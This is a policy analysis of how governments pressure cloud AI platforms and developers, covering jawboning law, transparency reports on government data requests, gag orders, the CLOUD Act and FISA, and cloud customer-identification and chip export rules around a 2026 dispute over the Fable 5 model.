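| The official's words | "What risks have you seen in this model?" | "Please suspend it until we have tested it." | "Please suspend it, or we will reconsider your contracts." |
| Tone | Neutral | Urgent but polite | Polite, then menacing |
| Authority | Export controls | Export controls | Export controls and influence over contracts |
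| Likely perception | A request for information | A request, perhaps a warning | A threat |
| Consequences mentioned | None | None | Lost contracts |
| Likely result | Persuasion | Persuasion, unless the context implies a threat | Coercion, if the aim is to suppress speech |

Officials can lawfully ask a platform questions in almost any setting. They need to know about dangerous models, and the platform can answer without suspending anything. A question can also hint at what officials want, as the one about taking WikiLeaks down probably did, but a hint without a threat of punishment would rarely make the question unlawful.

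The plea is harder to judge. If the platform had never had trouble with the department, a court would probably treat it as persuasion. If the same official had put export controls on a rival's model a week earlier and mentioned this in a private meeting, the platform could reasonably see the plea as a warning. Vullo's letters also did no more than encourage.

The threat over contracts looks most like coercion, and rephrasing it as a promise to renew them would not change that. The official could defend it as a concern about the department's own use of the platform, since a government may enforce its contracts and choose secure suppliers. That defence would be more convincing if the department applied the same standard to every platform, whether or not it had suspended the model.

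If the platform suspends the model after this third call and cites its terms of service, the developer has clearly suffered an injury. But unless someone reveals the call, the developer will have no more evidence than WikiLeaks had in 2010.

### Whether access to a model is speech

The developer might lose even with a recording of the third call, because *Vullo* forbids coercion only when it aims to punish or suppress speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether giving people access to an AI model counts as speech.

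The closest recent case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms moderate posts. Kosseff quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that platforms have First Amendment protection to the extent that they "create expressive products". A developer could argue that a model is such a product because the developer's staff decide through training what the model discusses and how. The government could reply that nobody at the company chooses individual answers, and that a working exploit is more like a tool than an opinion. A court might well protect a model's essay on politics but not its attack code, and a suspension removes both.

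Customers could claim a right to receive the model's answers. In *Murthy* the Court accepted such a right only for listeners with a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A business that uses Claude every day has a strong connection to the service, but it is unclear who the speaker would be. Anthropic's suits over its supply-chain designation don't settle that question, because its free speech claims concerned the government's treatment of the company.

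The official's motive is another source of uncertainty. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group whose views she opposed. An official who fears cyberattacks may not care what a model says about politics, and courts might see the request as ordinary security work even if it came with a threat. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* argues that *Vullo* left the limits of official pressure unclear even for ordinary speech.

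If access to a model is not speech, a developer would need another legal ground, such as a claim that the official exceeded the agency's powers. A Fable 5 customer made that argument in its lawsuit against the Commerce Department in June 2026, but it had a written order to challenge. An informal request may leave no order for a court to strike down.

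## What transparency reports disclose about government requests

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish transparency reports, which are periodic counts of the government demands they receive. The reports mainly count demands for information about customers, so none of their main categories fits a phone call in which an official, without issuing a written order, asks a company to change who can use a model. The officials who intervened in June 2026 wanted that kind of change.

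### What the companies count

Suppose US police suspect someone at the insurer that uses Claude of fraud. They could use a subpoena, often without a judge's approval, to get the name on the account, payment details and IP addresses. Companies call this non-content data. Prompts and answers are content, and police need a search warrant to get them. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* says that before issuing a warrant, a judge must find probable cause to believe that a crime occurred and that the data contains evidence of it.

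Most companies also count emergency requests, in which police ask for data without a subpoena or warrant because someone may be in danger of death or serious injury. Some count preservation requests, which require a company to save a copy of the data while police apply for a warrant.

National security demands are a separate category. A national security letter lets the FBI demand basic subscriber details without a judge's approval. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which a special court oversees, can also cover content.

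The table leaves out national security demands and preservation requests. Google's numbers come from its *Global requests for user information*, and OpenAI's 2026 numbers come from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Company | Period | Requests | Share where the company disclosed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer services | July to December 2025 | 27,412 | 66% |
| Microsoft, enterprise customers | July to December 2025 | 190 | 49% |
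| Google, all services | January to June 2024 | 236,520 | 82% |
| OpenAI | July to December 2025 | 309 | 68% |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 794 | Not on its summary page |
| Anthropic | July to December 2025 | 22 | 41% |

Google's current total is probably higher. It has risen in almost every half-year since 2009, when it was 12,539. Maynard's dataset, *Google User Data Requests*, runs to 2025. The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026) reports a similar trend across Apple, Google and Meta, based on a tally by Proton, which sells privacy products.

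Police rarely ask cloud platforms for business customers' data. Microsoft tries to redirect police to the customer, and in 96 of its 190 enterprise cases it either did so or had nothing it was obliged to provide. It handed over content in 45 cases, but says none of it was business, school or public-sector customers' content on Azure.

The platforms define these customers differently. Microsoft's main report includes anyone who buys an Azure subscription. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* includes a Google Cloud account only if Google bills it through offline invoicing, so a start-up that pays for Gemini by card would presumably not count.

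Amazon's figures are harder to compare with the others. It received 27,664 requests in the second half of 2020, up from 3,282 in the first half, according to GRC World Forums (2021). HotHardware's *Amazon Says Law Enforcement Requests For Customer Data Soared* (2020) had reported that subpoenas and search warrants in that first half were up only 23% on a year earlier. Amazon probably changed what it counted, since the total rose eightfold in six months. These numbers are also too old to show how often governments ask about AI customers today.

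Ranking Digital Rights (2025), which grades technology companies on how well they respect users' rights, ranked Amazon last, alongside Russia's VK. Its index covers much more than government requests, so the ranking is only weak evidence about Amazon's transparency reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same categories as the cloud platforms, but they say explicitly that content includes what people type into a model and what it answers. Government requests to OpenAI for content almost doubled, from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two such requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

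Anthropic's low figures don't measure how often governments seek Claude users' prompts. A warrant for a Bedrock customer's prompts would go to AWS, and Amazon would count it in its own total. The companies do not break these totals down by model, so outsiders cannot work out how many demands concern Claude.

### Why national security figures come in bands

Microsoft received between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025. They affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, an average of at least 67 per order. The number of accounts is therefore much more informative than the number of orders, although one person can have several accounts.

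Microsoft cannot legally be more precise. Before 2014, US technology companies could not publish anything about these demands. Microsoft and others sued, the government agreed to let them publish ranges, and Congress wrote the arrangement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

The act lets companies choose among reporting formats. Microsoft reports in bands of 500, which let it separate FISA orders from national security letters. OpenAI uses bands of 250 but has to combine all its national security demands, and reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses bands of 100 but reports only once a year, after a year's delay. It reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

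The government defends the bands by arguing that exact numbers could help hostile states and terrorists work out which services it watches closely and when it starts watching a new one. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. Microsoft says it disagrees with the restrictions.

### Gag orders and Microsoft's lawsuit

A gag order is a legal ban on telling the customer or the public about a government demand. In an ordinary criminal case, prosecutors ask a court for one. The FBI can impose one with a national security letter if it certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering someone's life. According to Microsoft, companies may never disclose that they have received a particular FISA order.

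In April 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over gag orders in criminal cases. It said it had received 2,576 of these orders with federal demands for customer data over about 18 months, and that 1,752 of them had no end date. Microsoft could therefore be barred forever from telling those customers that the government had taken their data. Before cloud computing, investigators would often have had to go to the customer for the data, so the customer would have known about the search.

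Microsoft argued that the gag orders violated its First Amendment right to speak and its customers' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. In February 2017 a federal judge let the First Amendment claim proceed but dismissed the Fourth Amendment claim because Microsoft could not sue over its customers' rights.

That October the Justice Department told prosecutors to justify each gag order individually and normally to ask for no more than a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit, so the court never decided whether indefinite gag orders were constitutional. The department's policy did not bind state or local prosecutors.

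Federal gag orders do not appear to have become rarer. Microsoft received 1,473 in the second half of 2025, compared with an average of about 860 per half-year in the period covered by its lawsuit. Microsoft also has more customers now, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that prosecutors ask for gag orders more readily. Including state and local orders, Microsoft received 1,823, an annual rate of about 3,650. That is slightly above the recent peak of 3,500 a year that Microsoft reported to Congress, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year*.

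Microsoft includes demands that come with gag orders in its published totals, so the public can see the number even when a customer cannot learn about a particular demand. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic told its customers about the Commerce Department's directive on the night it arrived, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported, but the directive does not fit any category in Anthropic's transparency report. No public evidence shows that Amazon was under a gag order, and the company described its silence about talks with officials as its own practice.

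### What governments can demand from a cloud

In March 2018 Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Under the act, a company that has to hand over data must do so wherever the data is stored. The law applies to American companies and to foreign companies with operations in the United States. The government still needs a warrant for content, and a company can challenge a demand that conflicts with another country's laws.

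The two platforms' records differ slightly. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says that AWS gave the US government no enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the US between 2020, when it began reporting this figure, and June 2025. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft gave US law enforcement content that three non-US enterprise customers had stored outside the US, including one customer in the European Union or a neighbouring free-trade country.

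AWS adds that it can hand over only what it is technically able to access. That limit protects customers less with Fable 5, because AWS retains prompts and answers and could presumably retrieve some of them for a court. If a European bank were exempt from retention, AWS would have much less to disclose, though police could still ask for the bank's own logs.

The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let foreign police send demands directly to US companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content in the first half of 2025, more than all the requests it received worldwide for enterprise customers' data in the following six months. British law also limits Microsoft to reporting national security requests in bands of 500.

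Section 702 of FISA lets the government direct companies to hand over the communications of particular non-Americans outside the United States without getting a warrant for each person. The foreign intelligence court instead approves the programme's rules each year.

In April 2024 Congress expanded the types of companies the government can compel under Section 702. The law already covered phone companies, email services and providers of remote computing, so it probably covered the big clouds. The new wording added other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A company that rents out space in a data centre could now be covered even if it doesn't deal with the people whose messages pass through its building. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording narrowly, but critics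 objected that this promise was not part of the law.

The same act extended Section 702 only until April 20, 2026. In its latest report, Microsoft describes the power as current law but does not mention that deadline, so readers cannot tell from it whether Congress kept the power, or the wider definition, in late 2026. Even if Congress let the law lapse, surveillance the court had already approved could continue until that approval expired.

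### The June 2026 events in these categories

Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* defines a government request as one in which an agency asks for information "about someone who uses Google services". Microsoft counts legal demands for customer data, and OpenAI and Anthropic count requests for user data. These definitions would exclude the main events of June.

| Event | Why it would not be counted | How the public found out |
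|---|---|---|
| Officials reportedly ask Amazon for feedback on Fable 5 | They want advice on a model, not customer data | An unnamed source |
| Amazon tells officials about a jailbreak | Amazon offers the information itself | Unnamed sources |
| Officials tell Anthropic to withdraw the models within 90 minutes | The request concerns access to a model | Unnamed sources on both sides |
| The Commerce Department issues its order to Anthropic | The order is binding but asks for no user data | Anthropic's statement |
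| Anthropic asks AWS to revoke access | The request comes from a company | AWS's status notice |
| Officials ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | The request concerns access to a model | OpenAI's blog post |

The order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline is the most surprising omission, because it was formal, written and backed by criminal penalties. Anthropic's figures would include a subpoena for one customer's email address but not this order.

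Amazon's *Information Request Report* (2016) came a little closer, separately counting court orders to remove users' content or accounts. Amazon had dropped that count by early 2019, according to *Amazon’s barely-transparent transparency report somehow gets more opaque* (2019), a news article reposted on a blog. Even if Amazon has since restored it, the count would probably exclude the June order, which was addressed to Anthropic and concerned a model, not a user's content.

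OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that the US government had asked it to limit the release of a new model. Its blog post, quoted in Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026), said that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request", so customers at least learned why they had to wait. But OpenAI's figures for January to June 2026 do not include the request, even though they cover the day the post was published.

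The GPT-5.6 preview came closest to fitting an existing reporting category. OpenAI reportedly gave officials the names of about 20 organisations that would use the model. A customer's name is non-content data, so the same disclosure would be counted in a transparency report if it were made in response to a subpoena, but there was apparently no subpoena. Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency. The organisations may have agreed to the disclosure, which would explain how it fitted the policy.

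The settlement over Fable 5 could create more disclosures of this kind. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to report any malicious activity to the government, and that his department could reimpose them. If Anthropic told officials about a suspicious customer under that agreement, it would disclose customer information without a specific request. None of Anthropic's current reporting categories covers this, even though officials would have obtained the information partly by threatening new restrictions.

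US law requires companies to report child abuse material that they find, and companies already publish how many of these reports they make. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic (2026) made 15,079. These totals show that companies can publish such numbers without identifying anyone.

### What the missing entries could look like

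Cloud platforms could add a section to their transparency reports on government contacts about models. It would need to define "contact" narrowly, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google constantly talk to officials as suppliers, and a count that included every sales meeting would be too large to be useful.

A workable rule would cover any conversation in which an official asks a platform to assess, restrict, suspend or keep offering a particular model, and any conversation in which the platform gives officials a security finding about such a model. Routine sales discussions and scheduled testing would not count. A question about "frontier models in general" should count if it leads to a discussion of a particular model, because otherwise both sides could avoid the rule by speaking vaguely.

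The table applies this rule to Amazon's reported contacts in June.

| Entry | Amazon in June 2026, according to press accounts |
|---|---|
| Number of contacts | At least two |
| Who raised the matter | Amazon, by most accounts |
| Agencies | The White House and the Treasury |
| Model and developer | Fable 5, Anthropic |
| Subject | A jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers |
| Action by the platform | None until Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access |
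| When the platform told the developer | Not public |

Most of this has already appeared in the press without obvious harm to security. The table contains no prompts and no description of the flaw. The last entry would be the most useful, because it could show whether Amazon warned Anthropic before it warned the government.

Agencies should keep matching records. A platform could leave out a call it wanted to hide, but would be less likely to if it knew the Treasury had also logged it. Officials who had pressed a platform too hard would face the same risk of exposure from the platform's records. Comparing the two sets would also show whether the companies and agencies were using the same definition.

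The platforms should publish exact numbers, because there would probably be few such contacts and a band of 0 to 99 would conceal almost everything. They could publish the totals every six months and the details once the developer had fixed the flaw, or after a year at the latest. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so most cases should not need the full year. A court could extend the limit if an investigation was still under way.

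The developer should hear in confidence much sooner, normally at least a day before officials act. Congress's intelligence committees, or the committees that oversee export controls, could receive a confidential account within a month. Congress already receives reports on national security letters twice a year.

Other companies have tried parts of this design. Apple counts requests about apps, songs and podcasts that governments suspect of breaking local law, as well as requests to restrict or delete accounts. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, describes individual requests it has refused, including one in which Norwegian police asked for detailed reasons why it had suspended several accounts. A short description like this can explain an unusual request much better than a count can.

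### Reasons for secrecy

As with any software flaw, some details have to stay secret until the developer has a fix. This justifies withholding the technique, and perhaps the model's name for a few weeks, but once the flaw is fixed, it is a poor reason to hide that a conversation took place.

Investigations can justify a longer delay. If a platform reported that the FBI had asked about misuse of one small model, a criminal who used it might guess that he was the target. A delay that an official must justify and a judge can review would deal with this, much as a gag order with an end date does now.

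A stronger objection to publishing these records is that it could discourage candour. A platform's researchers may be less willing to share an early, uncertain finding if the company must later publish a record of it. The platform might also call a model's developer less often, or its executives might raise concerns at dinners where nobody keeps records. Officials also need to be able to ask naive questions. This objection is strongest for requests for advice, so platforms could publish only the number of those requests and the agencies that made them.

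The argument against disclosure is much weaker for a request to suspend a model. An official who makes such a request is trying to affect thousands of customers who have no chance to reply, and should expect to defend it later. Disclosure would also give a developer some of the evidence that WikiLeaks lacked in 2010.

Disclosure can itself harm developers. Customers and investors could read a count of two contacts about a model as proof that it was dangerous, even if both turned out to be false alarms. A rival platform could also make a weak complaint to get a developer's name into the report. Publishing the outcome of each contact with the count would help, especially if the developer could add a short reply.

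On balance, platforms should disclose the details of requests to suspend a model but only totals for requests for advice. They should also disclose the details of a finding they volunteered if officials act on it. By this standard, the public should eventually get a full account of Amazon's warning.

### Existing laws and proposals

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and hosting companies, requires companies to publish the number of orders they receive from member states' authorities to act against illegal content or provide information about users. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025 under this rule. Google's *EU DSA Report* says that its figures are not necessarily comparable with the ones Google publishes voluntarily, because the methods differ. The rule does not cover American officials or informal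 requests, so these counts would not have included the events of June.

The Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards drawn up by civil society groups, go further. Under the 2021 version, companies should report government demands to remove content or suspend accounts, including demands based on a company's own terms of service, and governments should disclose the demands they make. This is close to the design above, but the principles are voluntary and were written for posts and accounts, not AI models.

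In the United States, Senator Rand Paul and Representative Jim Jordan proposed the Free Speech Protection Act in 2023, which would have required regular public reports on federal agencies' communications with online platforms. One advantage of putting the duty on agencies is that disclosure does not depend on a company's willingness to embarrass an important customer. The bill was aimed at officials who wanted posts removed, and it did not pass.

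California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is a closer precedent for reporting volunteered findings. It requires large developers to report certain serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which is to publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027. A cloud platform that found a jailbreak in someone else's model would not have to report it under this law. The summaries would also omit the agency, the model and the action taken, which readers would need to understand a case like Fable 5.

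## Rules that would make cloud providers identify and report customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are (a requirement often called "know your customer"), keep records and report suspicious transactions. Since 2021, US officials and researchers have tried to design similar rules for cloud providers. Most of these proposals are meant to show governments who is training powerful new models, so they would do much less about people who misuse existing models.

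### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves and have few ways to check it. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own that many. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from a small number of large cloud providers, which could also cut off a developer that broke the rules. The paper proposes four roles for these providers.

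| Role | What the provider would do | What it needs | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and training data from theft | Guards, firewalls, separation between customers | Good enough against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and how much computing they use | Account and billing data | Providers already did much of this |
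| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether they describe their work truthfully | Identity checks, plus measurements of the type and size of each job | Likely for identity, type and size, but not for the contents |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Control of accounts and machines | Easy for a whole account, but not for one model on rented machines |

A provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's data, because its billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the chips' combined top speed by the rental time and the share of that speed customers typically achieve gives a rough upper limit on the computing the customer could have done. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months. Very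 few customers rent that much, so the provider could ignore nearly everyone else.

Training also looks different from serving a finished model because it keeps the chips steadily busy and sends a lot of data between machines but little to the outside internet. In interviews, six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect data on such activity to maintain their services. In one test, software trained on similar data was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved.

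Heim and colleagues doubt that such software would do as well in a commercial data centre, where jobs and hardware vary much more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it must report, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. The software would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and using the software to check their answers.

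The provider still couldn't tell whether the customer had run a particular safety test or what data the customer had trained on. Customers might eventually be able to prove such facts through confidential computing, in which the chip certifies one fact about a job and keeps the rest hidden, but this was largely experimental when the paper appeared.

A developer could also split a training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above the amount used for current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the training of a next-generation model. The argument is good as long as better models need much more computing, but Heim and colleagues acknowledge that technical progress could weaken that link.

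Heim and colleagues say they are not offering a finished policy, and warn that governments could misuse the information. They also worry that customers could move to countries with looser rules, and that a provider might help a developer evade oversight if the two were the same company or close partners. They want providers to check compliance and enforce rules as separate tasks, and developers to have a way to appeal.

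### The January 2024 proposal

The US government first sought such rules on January 19, 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order (EO) 13984. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for an attack and then quickly moving to new ones. In October 2023, President Biden's EO 14110 on AI added duties for foreign resellers and a requirement to report the training of large models.

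The Department of Commerce combined the two in its proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covered American providers of "infrastructure as a service", services on which customers can run software they choose, and those providers' American resellers. They would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, as well as the IP addresses used to manage the account.

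They would then have had to verify the identities of only the foreign customers and any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Each provider could have designed its own checks, as long as they let it form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would also have had to decide in advance what to do if a check failed.

This would have been little help in June 2026, when Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5, because an American insurer with three foreign claims handlers would still have counted as an American customer.

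Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes a separate reporting duty. A provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look at its own billing records. At a minimum, the provider would have had to name the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers would have reported to their American provider, which would have passed the information to Commerce.

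Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the wording could cover every sufficiently large model, even if its developer had no interest in hacking.

The commerce secretary would also have gained two "special measures", which could restrict or ban cloud accounts:

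- **Against a person:** the secretary could act against a foreigner with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of selling them to attackers.
- **Against a country:** the secretary could act against customers in a country where many people did this.

Either measure required an investigation and consultation with other agencies. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* notes that the proposal did not suggest any countries to target. Providers that broke the rules could themselves have faced penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind both orders.

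Heim and colleagues identified an important gap in these powers. Commerce would have learned that a foreign customer was training a frontier model, but it would have had no explicit power to make the provider stop the training over the risk of later misuse.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for both the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. His own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could have gone ahead with identity checks on direct customers. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the whole rule as a proposal in March 2025. Commerce appears never to have finished it.

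### The objections from industry

The cloud industry mostly disliked the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, calling identity checks costly, hard on small businesses and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". Small firms had particular reason to worry because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. The i2Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized businesses, submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

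Commerce tried to limit the cost by letting each provider fit its checks to its size and risks, and by letting American resellers adopt their supplier's programme. A provider with strong protections against abuse could also apply for an exemption. These measures probably would have helped, but a small hosting company would still have had to write a programme or prove it deserved an exemption.

The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim but argued that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks. Commerce had said in its proposal that it believed many providers already collected this information, and had decided not to require national identification numbers. Heim and colleagues offer a stronger defence by arguing that the few customers able to train frontier models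 are companies, while privacy law mainly protects individuals. But that supports only the training reports, because the identity checks would also have applied to individuals, such as a foreign student renting one small server.

ITIF and others warned that American providers would lose foreign business. Heim and colleagues accept this danger and want other countries to adopt similar rules. They suggest the United States could encourage this by limiting exports of advanced chips to countries that refuse, although the limits could hurt American chipmakers.

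In an earlier consultation, some companies told Commerce that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. They could use a false identity or buy through a reseller that asked no questions. Commerce's answer was to make foreign resellers check their customers too, but it exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses a real customer's account, as Storm-2139 did with Azure keys it had stolen.

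The checks could still have been useful without stopping every attacker, because forging documents or stealing keys takes effort and a verified account gives investigators somewhere to start. This is a reasonable argument for checking customers who rent large amounts of computing power, but a weak one for checking every customer.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a narrower rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. The rule applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, which it defined as a set of machines joined by very fast connections and capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Biden's order had used the same figure to determine which clusters owners had to report to the federal government. Heim and colleagues noted that this threshold was too high to catch every cluster that could train a frontier model.

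If a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for
- assess whether it planned to train a covered model
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run its models.

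SB 1047 would have treated American and foreign customers alike, so it could have revealed dangerous training by a domestic company, which the federal proposal would have missed. Its shutdown requirement also went further on enforcement. But an operator would have had to tell the state about a training run only if the attorney general asked.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, places no equivalent duties on cluster operators.

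### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

Recent federal efforts have focused on chips. In 2023 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, tightened its ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. However, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the companies still seemed free to rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. According to the research company Kharon, BIS warned in May 2025 that cloud services for training Chinese companies' models might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover most ordinary commercial rentals.

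On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says the Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not passed it. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

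An interim BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the power of about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

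The rule also creates a kind of duty to identify customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. A supplier has to resolve any doubts before it ships the chips. This partly answers the worry about losing foreign business, because foreign data centres that want American chips will have to check their customers too.

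The legal basis is weaker, because BIS's advisory opinions had left cloud computing outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it needed new powers. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

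| | Which customers | What triggers the duty | What officials could get | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign | Opening or keeping an account; training a large model | Reports on training | Apparently never finished |
| SB 1047 | All | Using enough computing to train a covered model | Records on request | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign, under rules BIS would write | Remote access to controlled items | Licence applications | Passed the House only |
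| November 2026 rule | Companies tied to China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Access to the power of about 750 H100 chips | Licence applications | In force |

### Why these rules miss ordinary misuse

Using a finished model for a cyberattack takes very little computing. In the hypothetical attack on a power company from the discussion of abuse monitoring, a group made 1,000 requests to one model. A model performs about two operations per parameter per token. If each request involves 10,000 tokens and the model uses a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for each token, the whole attack would take about 2 × 10^19 operations.

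The threshold in Biden's order was five million times higher than the amount of computation the group's requests needed. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At a third of that speed, one chip would finish the group's requests in about 17 hours. The November 2026 rule starts at 750 such chips.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the power company's own security team could use as much computing to find and fix the same weaknesses.

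Measuring the hardware would not help either. On a managed model service, the same machines may answer thousands of customers at once, so the attackers' requests would barely affect electricity use or network traffic. The platform would have to rely on abuse monitoring to find the attackers.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They exclude services that provide access to ready-made models, and say their approach works best for risks from large-scale training and deployment. The 2024 proposal probably excluded Bedrock's ordinary model access too, because a customer who only sends prompts to Claude isn't running software of its own choice. But the same AWS account usually lets the customer rent machines, so AWS might still have had to identify a foreign Bedrock customer. The proposal probably would not have required an identity check for a customer buying directly from Anthropic.

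The Remote Access Security Act might eventually apply to more than chips. If Congress passed it and BIS added a frontier model to the list of controlled items, BIS could argue that sending prompts to the model was remote access to it. That would give officials a better legal basis for an order like the one against Fable 5, but it would not help a platform recognise a dangerous request.

Both kinds of oversight are still necessary. Only oversight of training can warn officials about a powerful model before its release, or about one that a developer never intends to sell. But once a model is on sale, its host and developer are much better placed to detect misuse.

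### A published duty or a private call

A reporting duty sets out in advance what a company must report, to whom and about which customers. In 2024 Commerce published its plan for such a duty and gave the public three months to comment. A foreign developer could have learned from the plan that renting enough computing would lead to a report. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had no published rule to consult on when Amazon would take a problem with Fable 5 to the government, or which officials Amazon would call.

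A duty to report also gives companies less freedom to choose what they report. If all platforms had to report serious jailbreaks, Amazon would have to report those in its own Nova models as well as those in Claude. It could still play down its own problems, but officials could compare its reports with other companies' and penalise it for omissions.

The 2024 proposal also required officials to investigate and consult other agencies before restricting a customer's access. The order against Fable 5 went out without an interagency review. Publishing such requirements can't guarantee that officials will act carefully, but it makes skipped steps easier to see.

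Private advice is much faster than rulemaking, and it can cover problems that nobody foresaw. Commerce worked on its customer identification rule for more than three years without finishing it, while Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's release. None of the proposals above would have required Amazon to report that finding, because it concerned a flaw in a finished model. A broad reporting duty could also lead platforms to report every doubtful case to protect themselves, leaving officials with too many reports to read.

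Even if the rule requiring reports is public, the reports could stay secret. The training reports proposed in 2024 would have gone to the Commerce Department, so the public would have needed totals like those in transparency reports to know how often providers sent them.

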